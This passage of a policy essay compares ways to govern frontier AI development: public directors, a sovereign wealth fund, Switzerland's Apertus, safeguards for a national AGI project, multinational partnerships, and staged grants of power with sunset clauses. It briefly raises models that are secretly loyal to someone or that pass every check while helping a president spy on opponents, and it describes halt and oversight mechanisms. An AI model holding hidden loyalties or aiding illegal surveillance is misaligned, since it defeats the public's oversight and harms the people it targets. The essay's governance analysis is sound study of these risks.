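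*An End to AI Competition*, from the free-market think tank American Action Forum, warns that companies would use their public directors to win government contracts and lobby for rules that keep out new competitors. It also questions whether anyone could enforce the bill's ban on coordinating competing companies, since all the public directors would have the same goals. Enforcing the ban could also do harm. If every developer were about to release a dangerous kind of model, the commission might want them all to wait, and a company could argue that this was illegal coordination.

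In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. A 5% stake in the same companies would pay about $100. The bill bars payments that would require selling shares, so the companies would presumably have to pay the fund about $350 billion a year in dividends. That would pressure the commission to favour growth, whatever its official goals. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) shows that the bill has not moved since the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee in June. It will lapse when the new Congress begins in January.

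Companies can also share their wealth without involving the government. In October Anthropic committed 5% of its shares, subject to shareholder approval, to a fund it would own. The board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by half, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). The fund may do a lot of good, but it would give the public no control over Anthropic's models.

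Each administration has a reason to keep the government's shares in a company as a source of influence, even when the stake is small and should be easy to sell. DeHaven, of the Cato Institute, calls this a "ratchet effect" in The Daily Signal's *America, the Hedge Fund* (2026) and warns that a later administration could use today's stakes to pursue its own aims. A $7 trillion holding would also be very hard to sell without driving down the price.

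### A public laboratory

Switzerland has a working example in Apertus, a family of models released in September 2025 by two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. Version 1.5 followed in July 2026, with better reasoning and the ability to handle more than text, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). The developers published the training data and code as well as the finished models. The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces Apertus as a fully open language model* reports that they based the models' handling of sensitive topics on a "Swiss AI Charter" drawn from the country's constitutional values.

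This openness explains the good ratings for accountability and covert influence. An official who wanted Apertus to favour a party or a foreign government would have to hide the change from anyone who inspected the data. A public laboratory also gives the government its own experts, who can tell when a company's claims are implausible. It can reduce dependence on suppliers too. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes how the canton now does its own translation with a version of the smaller Apertus model that a local company adapted.

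The Swiss trained Apertus on at most 4,096 chips, far too few for a frontier model. In 2023, Schneier on Security's *On the Need for an AI Public Option* put the computing cost of a competitive model at more than $100 million and argued that governments could afford it. By one projection, the leading training run may cost $6.6 billion by 2028. The United States could still afford that, but a public laboratory at the frontier would need many more chips from Nvidia and would attract more lobbying, making it more vulnerable to capture.

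A frontier laboratory probably couldn't be as open as Apertus, because even a government that closed the laboratory couldn't recall a model that people had already downloaded. The government could instead keep the weights secret and let approved auditors inspect the training data, which would preserve much of the protection that openness gives against hidden changes.

### Safeguards inside a national project

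A single national project rates badly because a few people would make decisions of enormous value in secret, without domestic competitors to expose them. Overseers would depend on the project for information and could come to share its aims, as Congress's atomic energy committee did with the agency it oversaw. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes safeguards for such a project but takes no position on whether the government should create one.

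One proposed arrangement is designed mainly to make training runs easy to stop and hard to continue. Any member of the technical staff could halt a run through a designated colleague. They would have to justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams, perhaps within the hour, and a credible concern would reach the project's board within several more hours. The board would then decide whether to resume. The president could also order an immediate halt.

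Before each new step, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the step is safe enough. They would do this before training began, after its first stage, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before the model got access to any new systems or data. Each step would need approval from a supermajority of the board, whose powers would come from an act of Congress.

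Requiring more votes makes bribery harder. Suppose each member of a five-member board has an independent 20% chance of being improperly influenced to approve a dangerous model. A single official with the same risk would be compromised 20% of the time. The chance that enough members are compromised to approve the model is about 6% if approval takes three votes, and under 1% if it takes four. But under a four-vote rule, two members can block a safe model. A rival country with a 20% chance of influencing each member to vote no would succeed about 26% of the time. A supermajority rule therefore suits decisions where approving a dangerous model would be much worse than delaying a safe one.

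Other safeguards protect the reporting of bad news. An employee who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous by having a colleague argue the case. The project might also have its own special inspector general, although presidents have shown they can dismiss inspectors general.

These measures mostly guard against accidents. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* does not cover the concentration of power, and it proposes limiting the board to technical safety as far as possible. A model that reliably did whatever the president asked could pass every check and still help the president spy on opponents.

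A narrower design would address this by centralising only pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The project would pre-train models and test them for catastrophic risks, and the law would ban it from almost everything else. More than five private companies would then finish the models, build products and compete to sell them. The project would have no domestic rival to race against, and it couldn't charge customers monopoly prices or use its models for lobbying.

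The ban would be hard to enforce. Whoever holds a pre-trained model can finish training it for their own purposes at a fraction of the original cost. The project would also need capable models to assist its research, so it would always have some ready to use. And developers now use a lot of computing power in the later stages of training, so competition between the companies could still become a race.

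### Sharing control between countries

A multinational project is harder for one government to misuse because its partners can object. Bribing one member usually won't win a decision, but a spy can steal secrets through a single careless member. Accountability is weak because voters can remove only their own government's delegate.

The proposals differ most over whether the United States takes part. Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies form a partnership to train frontier models in secure facilities. The partnership would start with a pilot project and increase investment gradually, depending on the results. It would then absorb the members' remaining projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Absorbing those projects would be the hardest step to undo, because until then a member could leave and rely on its own developers.

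In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (University of Oxford AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Abecassis, Barry and colleagues propose a partnership of middle-sized economies without the United States or China. They argue that countries that import American or Chinese models risk losing access to them, while countries that build their own duplicate each other's spending. By pooling chips, researchers and data, and perhaps sharing the cost of pre-training, the members could reach the frontier. Each member could then finish a shared model in its own way, which would spread power more widely than a single finished product would.

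The blueprint is optimistic about resources. By its own figures, the United States had almost 14 times as much AI computing power in October 2025 as the other G7 countries combined. The blueprint also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working outside the United States and China, but some of them have moved to American companies and may not want to go home.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests a precedent in which one country began with most of the power. Eleven countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites. The United States started with about 61% of the votes under a temporary agreement. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped each member's share of the votes at 40%. The United States accepted this partly because a telephone satellite is of little use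 without foreign countries to call. It needs partners less for AI, so it would probably have to promise to share power before the project had a decisive lead.

Under Bostrom's "open global investment" model, one or more companies would develop AGI instead of a joint government project, and people all over the world could buy their shares. The companies would have stronger internal governance, and their home government would regulate them or join them in a partnership. Bostrom describes the model as close to the status quo and offers it for comparison, without great confidence that it is best.

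The Open Global Investment model rates about the same as regulated private development, except that foreigners share more of the profits. It would also make the government less likely to seize the companies, which protects shareholders from a corrupt government but would equally obstruct an honest one that needed to take control. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* presents the model as a temporary system, meant to keep development reasonably safe while people work out something better.

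### Building the government's abilities first

Whichever arrangement a country chooses, its government will need people who understand frontier models. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build this expertise now, before they know which rules they will need, because waiting for certainty may leave too little time. Winter and Bullock contrast their approach with a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, for the government to ban private work on transformative AI and run its own project.

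Under Winter and Bullock's plan, developers would report on their frontier systems, and their employees could safely warn officials about risks. Governments would prepare to test models before release, set security standards for model weights and share information with close allies. Regulators could also update legal definitions quickly as the technology changed. Winter and Bullock expect the burden on companies to be negligible and taxpayers to bear most of the cost.

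That cost would be modest. Even if Congress multiplied the federal AI testing centre's budget by a hundred, the centre would have less than half of what the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs.

This plan makes good use of any time spent waiting for reform. But an agency that understands frontier models is also better able to run a takeover, and its expertise doesn't make it independent, because a president who can dismiss its experts can also direct them.

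### Handing over power in stages

A middle course between immediate control and waiting for full reform would give the government one power at a time. It would get each new power only after a matching safeguard had worked in practice. One possible order is:

1. The government learns of large training runs and sees test results. By then it needs testers of its own, and developers' employees need a protected way to reach them.
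2. It can delay a release for a fixed period, such as 60 days. Before that, officials must have a record of writing down their reasons, and a court must be able to review them within days.
3. It can use frontier models more widely in policing, intelligence and the armed forces. It must first publish rules for how those models behave and keep logs that legislators can read.
4. It can refuse permission for a training run. By this stage outside auditors must have published findings that embarrassed the government and kept their jobs.
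5. It can own developers or start a national project, once the earlier safeguards have survived a change of administration. Each major step in the project would need the approval of several independent parties, and the whole arrangement would have an expiry date.

Publishing the rules a model is meant to follow lets outsiders notice when officials change what it will do. The rules could forbid the model to help anyone break surveillance law or stay in office illegally. But they can't reveal whether the model is secretly loyal to someone, so auditors would also need the training data.

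Logs are only useful if the people they describe can't edit them or watch who reads them. The CIA could search Senate investigators' files because it ran the computers. Congress should therefore receive copies of the AI logs directly, on machines it controls, and have staff who are cleared to read them.

Approval by several parties works best when they answer to different people. It is harder for one person to control a company, a regulator and a congressional body than three agencies under one president. All the parties should have to agree before something dangerous goes ahead, but stopping it should not require all of them to agree. Otherwise, one captured party could prevent a needed halt.

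The obvious objection is that the scheme would be too slow. The fifth stage could not begin until the president's term ends in 2029, and some forecasters expect AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027. An emergency clause could let the government skip a stage for 30 days, or longer if Congress voted to extend the power. This clause would be the scheme's weakest point, since a government could declare an emergency to avoid the safeguards.

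### Stopping a government from keeping the powers and dropping the safeguards

Courts can remove a safeguard on a power and leave the power in place, even if no one intended that result. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau with a director whom the president couldn't dismiss at will. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down that protection but kept the agency and all its powers, which gave the president more control over them.

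Congress can guard against this by writing into the law that the power ends if the safeguard does, which would give a president who wanted to keep the power a reason to keep the safeguard. For example, if a court struck down an AI board's protection from dismissal, the government would lose its authority to block models or run the project. The same clause could apply if the president left the board without enough members to vote, or if an audit was more than a few months late.

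Expiry dates shift the burden of winning votes from a power's opponents to its supporters. Congress may have to override a veto to end a national emergency, but either chamber can end an expiring power by refusing to renew it. Expiry dates have a mixed record, however. Congress put them on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act of 2001, made 14 permanent in 2006, and renewed the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020. Renewal of AI powers should therefore require a fresh audit and a separate vote, so that legislators can't slip it into a large spending bill.

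None of this stops a president who ignores the law, as happened with the inspectors general, so outsiders would need ways to enforce it. The law could let developers, states and members of Congress sue, and require judges to suspend the authority while they heard the case. Congress could fund the project a few months at a time. The law could also require data-centre operators to cut off computing power once the authority had expired, and make their staff personally liable if they didn't.

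Those measures depend on people outside the government having something they can withhold from it. In the first four stages, private developers keep their own models, researchers and computers, so a government that broke the rules would face capable opponents. A national project that absorbed them would remove that protection, and a law requiring the government to restore it would work only if the government chose to obey.
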